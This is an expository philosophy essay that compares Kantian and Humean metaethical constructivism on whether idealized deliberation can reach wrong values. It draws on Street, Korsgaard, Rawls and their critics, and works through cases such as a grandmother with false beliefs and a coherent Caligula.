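# Kantian and Humean constructivism on whether idealized deliberation can reach wrong values

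## What does it mean for values to be constructed, and what would a mistake be?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what, if anything, makes claims about value true. Constructivists hold that claims about reasons and values are true because they follow from the standpoint of someone who values things, and that there are no facts about value independent of that standpoint. The two main forms of constructivism, Kantian and Humean, are named after Immanuel Kant and David Hume and differ over how much follows from the bare fact that someone values something. This difference bears on whether people could still end up with the wrong values if they thought about what to value for as long as they liked, consistently and with every relevant fact.

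That question builds on an older one from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods value piety because it is good, or whether it is good because they value it. In *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, Walden (2015) generalises this choice to any property and any group of valuers. For example, do people value friendship because it is valuable, or is it valuable because they value it?

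Realists give the first answer. They hold that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone values or would value, and that human valuing is at best a good guide to them. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, compares the realist's moral facts to the fact that the Earth goes round the sun, which nobody's thoughts or feelings affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), many philosophers use "realism" more loosely, to include views on which moral truths depend on mental states. The narrow usage suits the Euthyphro question better, because the loose one doesn't distinguish the two options Socrates posed.

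Constructivists give the second answer. The philosopher Sharon Street, who has done the most to develop the Humean version, wrote in 2012: "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around." Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes this line as the core of Street's position and notes that Street's argument against realism is a separate one, about evolution.

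Walden thinks that people want morality to be humane, meaning grounded in human nature and within human reach, but also aspirational, meaning better than a tidier version of their own parochial opinions. If value comes from valuing, it is easy to explain how morality could be humane and hard to explain how it could be aspirational. For a realist, the humane part is the hard one. Walden's solution is a construction that never finishes, so that value always lies somewhat beyond what anyone has so far come to value. The worry about idealized deliberation is a form of the wish for an aspirational morality, because people want there to be something for their deliberation to get right.

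### Cakes, trials and bets

The word "constructivism" entered moral theory with lectures that the political philosopher John Rawls published in 1980, but the model many philosophers associate with it is older. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) compares three ways a procedure can be related to a just result.

If the fair way to divide a cake is equally, a group can do so by having one person cut it and take the last piece. That person will cut equally, since any other division would leave them with the smallest share. The standard for the right result is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that result, since a court can follow the law carefully and still convict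 an innocent person.

Gambling, by contrast, is an example of what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, where the result is right, whatever it is, provided that people have properly followed the procedure. Suppose that four friends start with a hundred pounds each and make a series of fair bets, which for Rawls means that the expected gain is zero, everyone bets voluntarily and nobody cheats. The final distribution is fair whether one of them goes home with all four hundred or they all leave with what they brought. There is no further fact about who ought to have won for the betting to reveal.

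On a common reading, constructivists think that value is settled by a procedure, like the winnings, and realists think that it is independent of any procedure, like the defendant's guilt. Christine Korsgaard, the leading Kantian constructivist, makes nearly the same distinction. She calls her position "procedural realism", on which moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them. She contrasts it with "substantive realism", on which the procedures are correct because they track moral facts that already existed.

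The comparison with gambling fails in one respect. Rawls insists that the players must actually make the bets. A distribution is not fair just because it could have come about through fair bets, since almost any distribution could have. Constructivists about value do not usually require anyone to carry out their "procedure", which makes it an unusual one. Greif stresses that construction, for Street, is not a psychological process. On Street's view, people have the reasons that follow from their values and the facts, whether or not they ever work them out. This difference from gambling is less of a problem than it may look. Fair bets leave the outcome open, so only actual play can settle it, whereas a given set of values and the facts are supposed to settle an answer as premises settle a conclusion.

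### Standpoints and standards of reasoning

Street thinks constructivists were wrong from the start to talk of procedures. Street (2010), *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, proposes instead to define constructivism by an agent's practical standpoint, which is everything the agent values or takes to be a reason, together with whatever valuing as such involves. Normative truth then consists in "what is entailed from within the practical point of view" (Street, quoted in Walden).

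Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* reports two of Street's objections to the older definition. The first is that philosophers who are not constructivists also appeal to procedures. An ideal observer theorist, for instance, identifies what is good with how someone would respond under certain idealized conditions, which the theorist describes in purely natural terms. The second is that the procedure in Rawls's own theory does not seem to explain what makes institutions just. Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position", without knowing their own place in society. Street reads this as a device for working out what follows from values that liberal democrats already hold, such as freedom and the equality of persons. On her reading, those values, rather than the imagined choice, make a just institution just.

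Street wants to explain what a person's values entail without assuming anything about what people ought to value, so she looks for rules that belong to valuing itself. Her example is a man who says that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that he must buy a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason at all to buy one. Street concludes that he does not really judge that he has conclusive reason to go to Rome (or does not really judge that he has no reason to buy the ticket), rather than that he has made a false judgement about his reasons. This is because taking the means to one's ends is part of having ends. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude whether or not the person notices it. On Street's view, a person's normative reasons are whatever follows by such rules from what the person already values and from the non-evaluative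 facts.

Constructivists differ in how much of the normative world they try to explain in this way. Restricted constructivists explain only part of it. Rawls explains social justice, and T. M. Scanlon explains what people owe to each other. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on the reasons for it, and Scanlon denies that all of those reasons can be constructed. So a restricted constructivist can be a realist about everything that goes into the construction, and the Euthyphro question then arises again about those inputs. Thoroughgoing constructivists, such as Korsgaard and Street, try to explain every practical reason, and Korsgaard and Street have also tried to extend the account to reasons for belief. Only thoroughgoing constructivists answer the Euthyphro question completely,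 so only they are full rivals to the realist.

Southwood is not satisfied with Street's definition either. He argues that it excludes philosophers whom almost everyone counts as constructivists, such as David Gauthier, who derives morality from the desires of many separate individuals rather than from any one standpoint, and Jürgen Habermas, for whom the rules of actual deliberation matter. He also thinks it fails to distinguish constructivists from philosophers who simply base reasons on desires. He would rather define constructivists by their order of explanation. On his account, they hold that correct reasoning determines what reasons there are, whereas most people suppose that it responds to reasons that already exist. The standards of correct reasoning must not depend on the reasons that the constructivist is trying to explain.

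The choice of definition matters little for the dispute between Korsgaard and Street. Both think that the standards of correct reasoning come from what it is to act or to value, so both count as constructivists on either definition. Southwood's definition does have the advantage of explicitly using the word "correct", since much about idealized deliberation depends on what that word means.

### The two branches and two kinds of objectivity

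Kantian constructivists hold that some particular values or duties follow from the standpoint of anyone who reasons about what to do. Korsgaard, for example, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, by which she means the capacity to set ends for oneself through reflection.

Humean constructivists hold that the content of an agent's reasons depends on the attitudes the agent happens to start with, so no particular value follows from every standpoint. Street accepts the consequence that someone who had entered the world with radically different values would have had radically different reasons.

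Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, reduces the dispute to whether there is something you have to value if you value anything at all. Street says no, but he notes an exception, since she thinks every valuer is committed to taking the means to their ends. That commitment doesn't determine which ends to have. Answering yes may also rule out less than it seems to. Sebo reads Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir as holding that whoever values anything must value freedom, and he suspects that a person could honour that commitment while lying, stealing and killing. A Kantian who wants to rule out the torturer therefore needs a value with more content.

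"Objective" has at least two senses in this debate, which Hopster separates, so it is too simple to say that the Kantian believes in objective values and the Humean does not. In the realist's sense, a moral truth is objective if it is independent of attitudes, meaning that it holds whatever anyone thinks or feels. In the other sense, it is objective if it is invariant across standpoints, meaning that it follows from every agent's standpoint, however much these differ.

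Whether a value holds for every valuer is a separate question from whether it depends on attitudes. If Korsgaard is right that respect for humanity follows from the standpoint of every possible valuer, it would hold for all of them, but it would still depend on attitudes. In a universe where nobody valued anything, there would be no reason to respect anyone. If a realist is right about some value, it would hold even in that universe, but it might not follow from anyone's standpoint, in which case no amount of reflection on what people already care about would lead them to it.

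Invariance, unlike independence, also comes in degrees. Hopster, who builds on Street's position, uses this to defend Humean constructivism. He argues that because humans share most of their evolutionary history, many institutions and a growing stock of factual knowledge, many judgements may follow from nearly all human standpoints even if none follows from every possible one. He adds that ordinary people seem to think of morality in this graded way. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, published in 2013, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue but treated it as an objective one in only 15% of cases, compared with between 60% and 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday.

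These figures show that people do not treat all moral questions alike, but they are weaker evidence about which kind of objectivity people have in mind. Experimenters typically ask whether, when two people disagree, at least one must be mistaken. A participant may say yes because they think there is an independent fact, or because they think the same answer would follow from what both parties care about.

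### Deliberation that cannot err and deliberation that can

"Ideal deliberation" is also ambiguous, in a way that can seriously mislead. It may mean fully correct deliberation, which is whatever deliberation fixes the correct values on a given constructivist's view. By definition, such deliberation cannot go wrong. Or it may mean a specified procedure, which can be described without evaluative words by saying who takes part, for how long and with what information. For example, two hundred adults chosen by lottery might meet every week for thirty years, with access to every published study, and vote at the end. Whether they would reach the correct values is an open question for a Kantian or a Humean as much as for a realist, because they might tire, defer to the best speaker, or never think of the option that mattered.

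So a constructivist who compares value to the winnings from fair bets must still compare any actual deliberation to a criminal trial. The participants ought to reach whatever really follows from their standpoints, but no way of organizing the deliberation guarantees that they will. On this view, ideal deliberation cannot err because correct values just are what it yields, but that is plainly no reason to trust the two hundred adults.

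The constructivist could try to close the gap by specifying what fully correct deliberation consists in, but Sebo doubts that this is easy. If the conditions are "informed, consistent and imaginative", someone can ask why those and not others, and replying that knowledge and consistency are valuable assumes a value that nobody has yet constructed. Constructivists usually respond, as Street does in discussing the trip to Rome, that valuing anything already involves such standards. Even constructivists disagree about how far that response goes.

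Realists disagree with constructivists more fundamentally, about whether faultless deliberation can reach wrong values. Suppose a deliberator is informed, consistent, imaginative and tireless, and nobody could find a fault in her thinking without appealing to the right answer. If the constructivist's account of correct reasoning is right and she meets it, her values cannot be wrong. A realist says they still could be, just as a jury that makes no errors can convict an innocent defendant.

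There are at least five candidates for what a deliberator might get wrong. Most of the examples below adapt cases in Hopster and Greif. Caligula comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who used the Roman emperor as an example of someone whose values are wicked but coherent.

1. A false factual belief: Laura orders bluefin tuna because she does not know that the species is endangered, which would matter to her.
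2. A missed means to an end: Joe must be home before midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but he never puts the two thoughts together and stays where he is.
3. A conflict among one's values: a member of the Ku Klux Klan also cares deeply about equality and kindness.
4. A misjudgement of how much one cares about something: Alex smokes as if his health hardly mattered to him, although the projects he most wants to finish in his seventies depend on it.
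5. A wrong final end, held coherently and with full information: Caligula tortures people for fun, knows all the facts, and values nothing that tells against it.

Laura, Joe, the Klansman and Alex are all mistaken by the standards of their own values, which include what each would need to see the error. Both Kantian and Humean constructivists can therefore allow for such mistakes, though Greif doubts that Street can count Alex's as one. Realists, Humeans and Kantians disagree about Caligula. A realist can accept the description of him and say that he is wrong. A Humean who accepts it has to say that he is not wrong, because the torture conflicts with nothing in his standpoint. A Kantian agrees with the realist that Caligula is wrong but rejects the description. If every valuer is committed to valuing humanity, then so is Caligula, and like the Klansman he has failed to notice a conflict among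 his own commitments.

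## What can a deliberator get wrong on the Humean view?

Humean constructivists cannot say that Caligula is wrong if his values really are coherent, but they can say that most people are wrong about something. Street writes in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) that "it's easy to go wrong about one's reasons". She denies only that people go wrong by standards from outside their own values, writing of an agent in the same paper that "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms" (quoted in Greif).

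The same paper contains Street's test for these mistakes. On her definition, X is a reason for an agent A to do Y if and only if the judgement that X is such a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Street means this as an account of what a reason is, not only as a way of finding out what reasons one has. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo calls the view subjectivist because A's reasons depend on what A actually values.

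A's reasons don't depend on what anyone else values, though. Suppose two of her friends disagree about whether she has a reason to leave her job. On Street's view, A's values and circumstances settle the matter, so the friends cannot both be right. Greif points out that Street wants to avoid a kind of relativism on which the claim that A has a reason to leave could be true when one friend makes it and false when the other does.

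### What goes in and what comes out

The test has two inputs: A's practical standpoint and the non-evaluative facts, including facts that A has never heard of.

Street uses "judging" and "valuing" interchangeably, but she distinguishes both from desiring. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) retells her example of a man who will die of a diseased leg unless surgeons amputate it. He can want to live and also want to keep the leg, since people often want things that they cannot have together. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to save his life, he cannot knowingly judge that he has no reason at all to have the operation. Judgements about reasons commit people to further judgements in a way that mere wants don't. (By "desire" Street seems to mean a passing whim. On a richer notion of desire the contrast would be weaker.)

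A person's standpoint may not include everything she judges valuable. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he does not want one and is not sad to miss it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he holds that valuing something also involves being emotionally attuned to it, thinking that one has reason to be, and having some motivation to act. He proposes that a standpoint should include only the judgements that are part of valuing something in this fuller sense. That seems right, because otherwise anyone who judged a monk's life worthwhile would be under some pressure to live it.

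The test produces a set of true claims about A's reasons. Greif explains that, for Street, reasons are to judgements as truths are to beliefs. The set may exclude some of A's judgements and include reasons that A has never thought of.

Street illustrates this with two simple organisms. One consciously values only its own survival, and the other consciously values only its own death. Suppose each comes across a poisonous plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The first organism has a reason not to eat the plant, and the second has a reason to eat it. They have these reasons even if they never find out about the poison. If the plant were nutritious, their reasons would be reversed. Neither organism is mistaken in valuing what it values.

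### Why the rules are not further values

Something has to connect the inputs of deliberation to its output. It cannot be a truth about how people ought to reason that holds regardless of what they value, because Street rejects independent normative truths. For example, Greif notes that Street could not adopt a rule that only kind and compassionate values give people reasons.

Street's solution is that the rules are constitutive of valuing, so anyone who does not follow them is not valuing at all. She therefore denies that the man who sees no reason to buy a plane ticket really judges that he must get to Rome. She compares him to a "parent" who has no children. Such a person is not breaking a rule that parents ought to follow, because he is not a parent.

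A second rule is that nobody can judge both that they have a reason to do something and that they have no reason to do it. According to Greif, these two rules and the facts are most of what Street says about the procedure. In her 2012 paper she describes reasons as following from a standpoint "as a logical or instrumental matter".

The man bound for Rome fails to judge only because he has everything clearly in mind, which most people who overlook a means do not. Street, quoted in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, holds that anyone who judges that they have conclusive reason to pursue an end thereby also judges that they have reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". So a traveller who doesn't realise that only a plane would get her to Rome in time still has a reason to take one.

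In 2010, Street gave the example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann does have a reason to buy one, even though her project is absurd, because the reason comes from her valuing it. If Ann has never thought about how she will add up her daily totals, she has overlooked this reason. But if she knew she could not keep count without a calculator and still denied having any reason to get one, Street would have to doubt that she valued the counting.

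Does this really get from facts about valuing to facts about reasons without assuming anything normative? *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, breaks Street's reasoning into four steps:

1. Anyone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end, and clearly sees that some means is necessary, also judges that she has a reason to take the means.
2. If the means is in fact necessary, then by her own lights she has a reason to take it, whether or not she knows that it is necessary.
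3. So the judgement that she has a reason to take the means withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. So she has a reason to take the means.

The first three steps may be true just because of what judging is, but the fourth needs a further assumption. Suppose Anna judges that Bill has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that flying is the only way. Her judgement implies that Bill has a reason to fly, but he might not have one, because she might be wrong about his reasons. Someone who thinks that we can safely infer that Anna has a reason when she judges her own case must be assuming that her judgements settle what her reasons are.

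The objection is sound, but it is less damaging than it looks, because the extra assumption is constructivism itself, and Street has separate arguments for that, including her evolutionary argument against realism. It does show that the analysis of valuing cannot support constructivism on its own, since a realist can agree with Street about what Ann's love of counting commits her to and still deny that this gives Ann any reason to buy a calculator.

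### A grandmother with two false beliefs

The organisms and Ann are very simple cases, and most people value many things and have some of their facts wrong. Suppose that Nora looks after her eight-month-old grandson, Sam, and values four things:

1. She values Sam's health for its own sake.
2. She values the songbirds that nest in her garden, also for their own sake.
3. She values giving Sam a spoonful of honey at bedtime, but only because she thinks it will keep him well.
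4. She values her cat's freedom to go out whenever it likes, and she thinks that nothing counts against letting it out.

Nora has two false beliefs. She thinks honey is good for babies, but it can carry spores that cause botulism in children under one. She also thinks her cat catches only mice, but it has been killing fledglings, and the birds will be gone in a few years unless she keeps the cat indoors on spring mornings.

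Nora's concern for Sam's health survives scrutiny because nothing else she values counts against it. Greif interprets "withstands scrutiny" more strictly, to mean that a judgement follows from the person's other judgements and the facts. That test works well for means, but hardly any final end would pass it, since caring about songbirds does not commit anyone to caring about a baby, or the reverse. If ends like these survive, it must be because nothing else in the person's standpoint counts against them. By that looser standard, Nora's concern for the birds survives too.

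After idealized deliberation, Nora would no longer value giving Sam honey. She valued it only as a means to Sam's health, and her belief that it helps is false. Once she learns the truth, the same concern for Sam's health that seemed to support giving the honey gives her a reason to stop.

In the cat example, Nora is partly right. She values the cat's freedom for its own sake, so she still has some reason to let it out. But she is wrong that nothing counts against doing so, because keeping the cat in is necessary to protect the birds. Whether she should keep it in, all things considered, depends on how much she cares about each, and Street needs a further account of the relative strength of values to settle the question.

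So Nora has at least two reasons that she doesn't know about, one to stop giving Sam honey and one to keep the cat in on spring mornings. If asked, she would sincerely deny having either. Sam's doctor knows that honey is dangerous for babies, and a neighbour has been watching the nests, so each of them knows one of Nora's reasons better than she does. Greif adds that other people can also know someone's reasons better because they know that person's values better. An old friend who remembers Nora cancelling a holiday to guard a nest may realise that she cares more about the birds than she admits.

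None of these people can give Nora a reason by appealing to something she doesn't care about. If the neighbour wants the cat kept indoors because it spoils the look of the street, that is a reason for Nora only if she cares about the look of the street or about something else it bears on.

### Lone values and abandoned ones

Nora can question any of her values, but not all of them at once. Mitchell-Yellin compares this to Neurath's boat, whose sailors repair it at sea and can replace any plank while standing on the others. In his own example, if he judges that dancing is worthless, he can no longer hold that his desire to dance is a reason to go to a party. But he can also question his low opinion of dancing. If that opinion conflicts with other things he values, he may have to give it up, and then the desire may be a reason after all.

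Street concludes that if an organism has only one value, that value is neither correct nor incorrect, because the standards of correctness for a value come from other values. The value can still make an action such as eating a plant correct or incorrect.

Greif asks why a value cannot support itself. A man who values his life because he values his life may be reasoning in a circle, but he plainly still values his life. So Street cannot say that a ban on circular reasoning is constitutive of valuing. Greif is right about the man, but Street has a reply that does not depend on what valuing involves. If values could support themselves, every value would count as supported, and support could not distinguish correct values from incorrect ones.

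Greif describes a harder case, in which someone reflects badly, wrongly concludes that one of her values is incorrect, and abandons it. Her reasons now follow from her remaining values, and they will change again if she makes another such mistake. Greif objects that what is right for her then depends on her errors, which makes her reasons harder to take seriously.

How bad this is depends on which value she loses. Suppose Nora reads a foolish article and concludes that there is no point in having Sam vaccinated. Her concern for his health still gives her a reason to have him vaccinated, so she is mistaken and could find that out. But suppose a bad argument persuades her that songbirds do not matter, and she stops caring about them. Nothing else she valued required her to care about them, so nothing in her new standpoint shows that she went wrong. She made a mistake by the standards she had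 at the time, and in doing so lost the standard that would have exposed it. A deliberator can therefore lose a final end through plain error and then pass every later check for coherence and information.

### What exactly follows from a standpoint?

Street says a normative claim is true when it follows from within the practical point of view. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) think this conflates two kinds of reasoning.

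Ann starts deliberating from her plan to count blades of grass and the fact that a calculator would help, and she ends by deciding to buy one. She thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons, so "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" is not the conclusion of her deliberation. Someone could derive that sentence by combining a general account of valuing with a report of what Ann values. But that would be theoretical reasoning about Ann, and constructivists wanted reasons to come from practical deliberation.

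Schwartz and Velasco's solution is that what follows from Ann's standpoint is the decision, "to buy a calculator". The claim that she ought to buy one is a claim that this decision follows. They treat a standpoint as a set of plans and beliefs, and they offer two ways to define when a set practically entails a decision. One is that the agent can reach the decision from the set by repeatedly applying rules such as the means-end rule. The other uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be:

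> A set of attitudes practically entails "to do Y" if and only if the agent does Y in every possible world in which all the beliefs in the set are true and all the plans in it succeed.

Ann plans to count blades of grass and believes she needs a calculator to do it. In every world where that belief is true and she counts the blades, she buys a calculator. So she ought to buy one.

People's attitudes rarely leave them only one option. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, a long way north, could drive, take the bus or walk. Schwartz and Velasco therefore allow a looser kind of entailment, which ranks the options by how well they satisfy the agent's attitudes as a whole. The agent ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options include. If driving comes out best, the traveller ought to drive, and if driving and taking the bus tie for best, she ought to do one or the other. It takes much less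 for her to have a reason to do something, which she has if doing it makes something she values more probable. She therefore has a reason to start walking north even though she ought to drive.

This changes the status of the rules. R. Jay Wallace had asked where they get their authority. If they come from an agent's values, they seem too contingent, and if they are independent normative truths, the constructivist is relying on the realism she meant to avoid. If they aren't normative at all, it is unclear why anyone should follow them. Schwartz and Velasco accept that the rules aren't normative. Whether a decision follows from a set of attitudes is a fact about possible worlds, and on their view it needs no further authority. A traveller who refuses to go north violates "you ought to go north", but she violates no additional principle by not taking the means to her end.

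Schwartz and Velasco support this with Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. Then it asks for another premise about that one, and so on forever. Reasoners have to be able to draw conclusions without first adding the rules of inference to their premises, and Schwartz and Velasco think this is as true of deciding what to do as of deciding what to believe.

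Another change matters more for the question of mistakes. The definition of "ought" relies on what the agent believes, whereas Street's test relies on the facts. Nora believes that honey keeps Sam well, so giving it to him comes out best by her beliefs and values, and the definition implies that she ought to give it. Street would say that Nora is wrong about this. The definition allows for mistakes by people who fail to work out what their attitudes entail, such as Joe, who never connects his plan to be home by midnight with the last train, but not by people who are missing a relevant fact, such as Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. Schwartz and Velasco could repair the definition by replacing the agent's beliefs with the relevant facts, which would bring it much closer to what Street had in mind.

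### Which of the five mistakes are left?

Street's own test recognises both Laura's mistake and Joe's, because each of them has a reason that they have not noticed. (If Joe did see that he needed the last train and still denied having any reason to catch it, he would no longer count as judging that he must get home, and it is a real difficulty for Street whether anyone can break a constitutive rule at all.)

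The member of the Ku Klux Klan who also cares deeply about equality and kindness is mistaken too, if he holds those values more deeply than his racism. But this depends on his having them. Greif imagines a Klansman who was thoroughly racist. He later changes, without learning any new facts about the people he hated, and deeply regrets what he did. On Street's view, he had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan at the time, so Greif concludes that he cannot be right to regret joining.

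On the Humean view, the man who now values equality can still be right that what he did was terrible by his present standards, and he can have excellent reasons to apologise. But he cannot truly say that he had reason not to do it at the time. Many people will think he ought to be able to say this.

Street also counts Alex, the smoker with plans for his seventies, as mistaken. Greif doubts this. He imagines that Alex sees the conflict between smoking and his plans clearly, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. Alex may have underestimated how much he values his health, or he may now value it less, in which case he is making no mistake. Street does not explain how to tell the difference, and Greif argues that any apparent case of misjudging one's values might instead be a change in them.

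But Greif has altered the case. Street's Alex has not yet seen how much his plans depend on his health, so he can be mistaken until he does. Even after the outburst, there would be evidence of whether his values had changed. If Alex goes on saving for those projects and is frightened by every cough, he probably still values his health as much as before. So Street can still allow for this kind of mistake if how much someone values a thing depends on more than their latest choice. That seems true of valuing in general, although in many cases nobody could tell whether a person had made a mistake or changed their values.

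Caligula's supposed mistake is the only one that Street's view rules out completely. He knows all the facts, so he has no false belief to correct. He also follows the rules of valuing, which require him to take the means to his ends and not to contradict himself. The only other possible source of error is his other values, and by description none of them gives him a reason against torture. He values many more things than the organism that values its own death, but his values as a whole are in the same position as its one value, because there is no further standard they have to meet.

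## Does valuing anything commit a deliberator to valuing humanity?

Humean constructivists find no mistake in Caligula's valuing torture, because nothing else he values counts against it. Kantian constructivists think every agent's standpoint contains something that counts against torture, and they look for it in what Walden describes as "practical reason as such", a generic faculty that all agents share.

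Korsgaard gives the best-known argument for the Kantian answer in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She tries to show that anyone who values anything must value humanity, first in themselves and then in everyone else.

### Reflection and practical identity

Korsgaard begins with the human capacity for reflection. On her view, an animal's desires simply move it, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once the person has asked, the desire alone cannot settle the matter, because it is what she is questioning. Even someone who acts on every whim treats her whims as reasons.

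People decide which desires to act on using what Korsgaard calls their practical identities. A practical identity is "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and so has special obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends. Korsgaard thinks an obligation is unconditional when someone would rather die than violate it, because she could no longer see herself as the person she values being.

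Korsgaard introduces identities to fill a gap she sees in one of Kant's arguments. Kant argued that a free will must act on some law that it gives itself. Korsgaard agrees but points out that this leaves open whom the law covers. Someone who thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests can adopt an egoist's law, and someone who thinks of herself mainly as a member of a nation can adopt a law that serves that nation. The moral law, as Korsgaard uses the term, requires people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. People will adopt it only if they think of themselves as one rational being among others, so Korsgaard needs to show that everyone is committed to thinking of themselves this way.

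Watts and Stern (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, remark that Korsgaard does not make the exact shape of her argument entirely clear. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent cannot act without taking something to be a reason.
2. She takes something to be a reason because of a practical identity in which she sees some value.
3. She can question each of her particular identities, and she may give it up.
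4. She cannot give up having some practical identity or other, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. She needs one because she is a reflective agent, not because she is an artist or a citizen.
5. So when she treats any particular identity as a source of reasons, she treats this need as important, and therefore values humanity in herself.
6. Reasons are not private: people can share them.
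7. So she must value humanity in everyone.

Suppose someone deliberates patiently, knows all the facts, and concludes that other people do not matter. If Korsgaard's argument works, this deliberator has overlooked a value she commits herself to every time she acts for a reason. Like the Klansman who also cares about equality, she has conflicting commitments, but she could not have avoided the conflict by caring about fewer things.

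### Must a valuer value herself?

Humeans have little reason to deny that agents need reasons, but they doubt that people get their reasons from valuing themselves under some description. For example, someone who keeps her cat indoors to protect songbirds seems to value the birds, and she need not be thinking about herself.

In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge (2005) gives the example of a hedonistic utilitarian who values only pleasure. He may value himself, but only as a potential source of happiness, much as he might value a hospital. Ridge suspects that "practical identity" has two meanings in Korsgaard's argument. It can mean a description under which someone values herself, or a conception of herself that makes it possible for her to value anything. Being a rational agent is plausibly part of everyone's identity in the second sense, since only rational agents can make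 judgements about value, but it doesn't follow that everyone values being one.

Korsgaard argues for this connection through her reasoning about identities, which she describes as a new version of an argument she finds in Kant. On her reading, Kant noticed that people's ends matter only because they matter to the people who have them, and inferred that those people must matter too. If my ends are good only because I have rationally chosen them, then my power to choose must be good too.

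Several philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), reject this inference because a condition of value need not itself be valuable. Ridge defends the point with G. E. Moore's idea that a whole may owe its value to a part that has none. For example, someone could think that things are good only if somebody has an inclination for them, and also think that inclinations are worthless or even bad. Some Stoics seem to have held a view like this, and Kant wrote that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations.

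Kerstein (2001), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, doubts Korsgaard's claim that people who do not value humanity must think they have no reason to do anything. In Korsgaard's version of Kant's argument, an end is good only if one person's achieving it would not stop others from achieving it too. Kerstein imagines Fran, who wants to be the sole winner of an accordion competition and the first and only wife of her co-worker Ron. Neither end is good by this standard. Fran may be selfish, but she can still think that she has reasons to practise, so she is not a sceptic about reasons.

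In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) no longer relies on the general principle that a condition of value must be valuable. She starts instead from what it means to value a person, which is to give weight to what that person chooses or cares about. She argues that you treat the objects of your own interests as worth pursuing only because they are your interests, and that doing so is valuing yourself.

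This avoids the example of the inclinations, since nobody values an inclination by giving weight to what it cares about. But the argument depends on why people pursue their ends. Nora would probably say that she protects the songbirds because they are beautiful or alive, not because she happens to care about them. Korsgaard has said much the same about mountain climbers. A climber asked why she climbs may talk about the views or about overcoming her fears, and she does not think that her desire to climb gives the climb its value. Ridge points out that this fits badly with the claim that things are good because people rationally choose them.

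A constructivist might reply that Nora is wrong about where the birds' value comes from. Once she realises that they are valuable only because people like her value them, she will have to value herself too, as a source of that value. Ridge thinks that even people who reject independent moral facts can resist this reply. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn hold that someone who calls a thing good is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. Nora may favour protecting songbirds whether or not anyone cares about them, and she can express that attitude by saying that the birds would matter even if nobody valued them.

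Street cannot use this reply, because she agrees with Korsgaard that things are valuable ultimately because people value them. But she doesn't need it, because Nora's caring about the birds may explain why Nora has a reason to protect them even if she doesn't value herself.

A nurse may despise herself and still work hard for her patients because she thinks they matter. Korsgaard wrote in 1998 that humanity, like everything else, gets its value from people's own acts of valuing. Ridge points out that everyone's humanity would then be valuable only if nobody could fail to value their own humanity, and the nurse seems not to value hers. Korsgaard can reply that the nurse is irrational, but she needs a sound argument to show that, and the nurse's case is evidence against the premise that acting for reasons already involves valuing oneself.

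### Asking whether anything matters

Korsgaard's argument about identities may seem to have an advantage over the argument from Kant, because it describes something that people do discover when they reflect. Her example is a communitarian, who thinks that people should see themselves as members of particular communities rather than as abstract individuals. If asked why his ties to his village matter, he may reply that human beings need such ties and that their lives are meaningless without them. He is then appealing to a need that he shares with all human beings and treating it as important, so his reason does not come from his village.

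The communitarian seems to value something universal, but he has an unusual theory about why his village matters to him. His neighbour may never have thought about what human beings need. She might love the village for its own sake. Even if she learned that she needed to love some village or other, she would not have to conclude that hers mattered because of that need.

Korsgaard argues that reflection leads everyone to see that they need practical identities because they are human beings, and then to the more basic question of whether it really matters if human beings live up to theirs. She says that "you have no option but to say yes", because otherwise you could have no reasons and could not act.

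Street (2012) objects that nobody can answer this question from the position in which Korsgaard asks it. The reflective agent has supposedly stepped back from every particular thing she values, but on a constructivist view, only her values could make one answer better than another. If she takes nothing to be a reason, nothing counts in favour of either answer. If she keeps some of her values, she can answer, but her answer depends on them. For example, Nora can say that it matters whether she lives up to being a grandmother, because she cares what happens to Sam.

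Street also asks what Korsgaard means by "must" when she concludes that agents must value their humanity. If Korsgaard means that they have a reason to value it regardless of what they care about, she is asserting the kind of independent normative truth that constructivists reject. If she means that nobody counts as an agent without valuing something, she is making a conceptual point, like saying that parents must have children. On that reading, someone who takes nothing to be a reason isn't an agent at all, so she isn't failing to do something she has reason to do.

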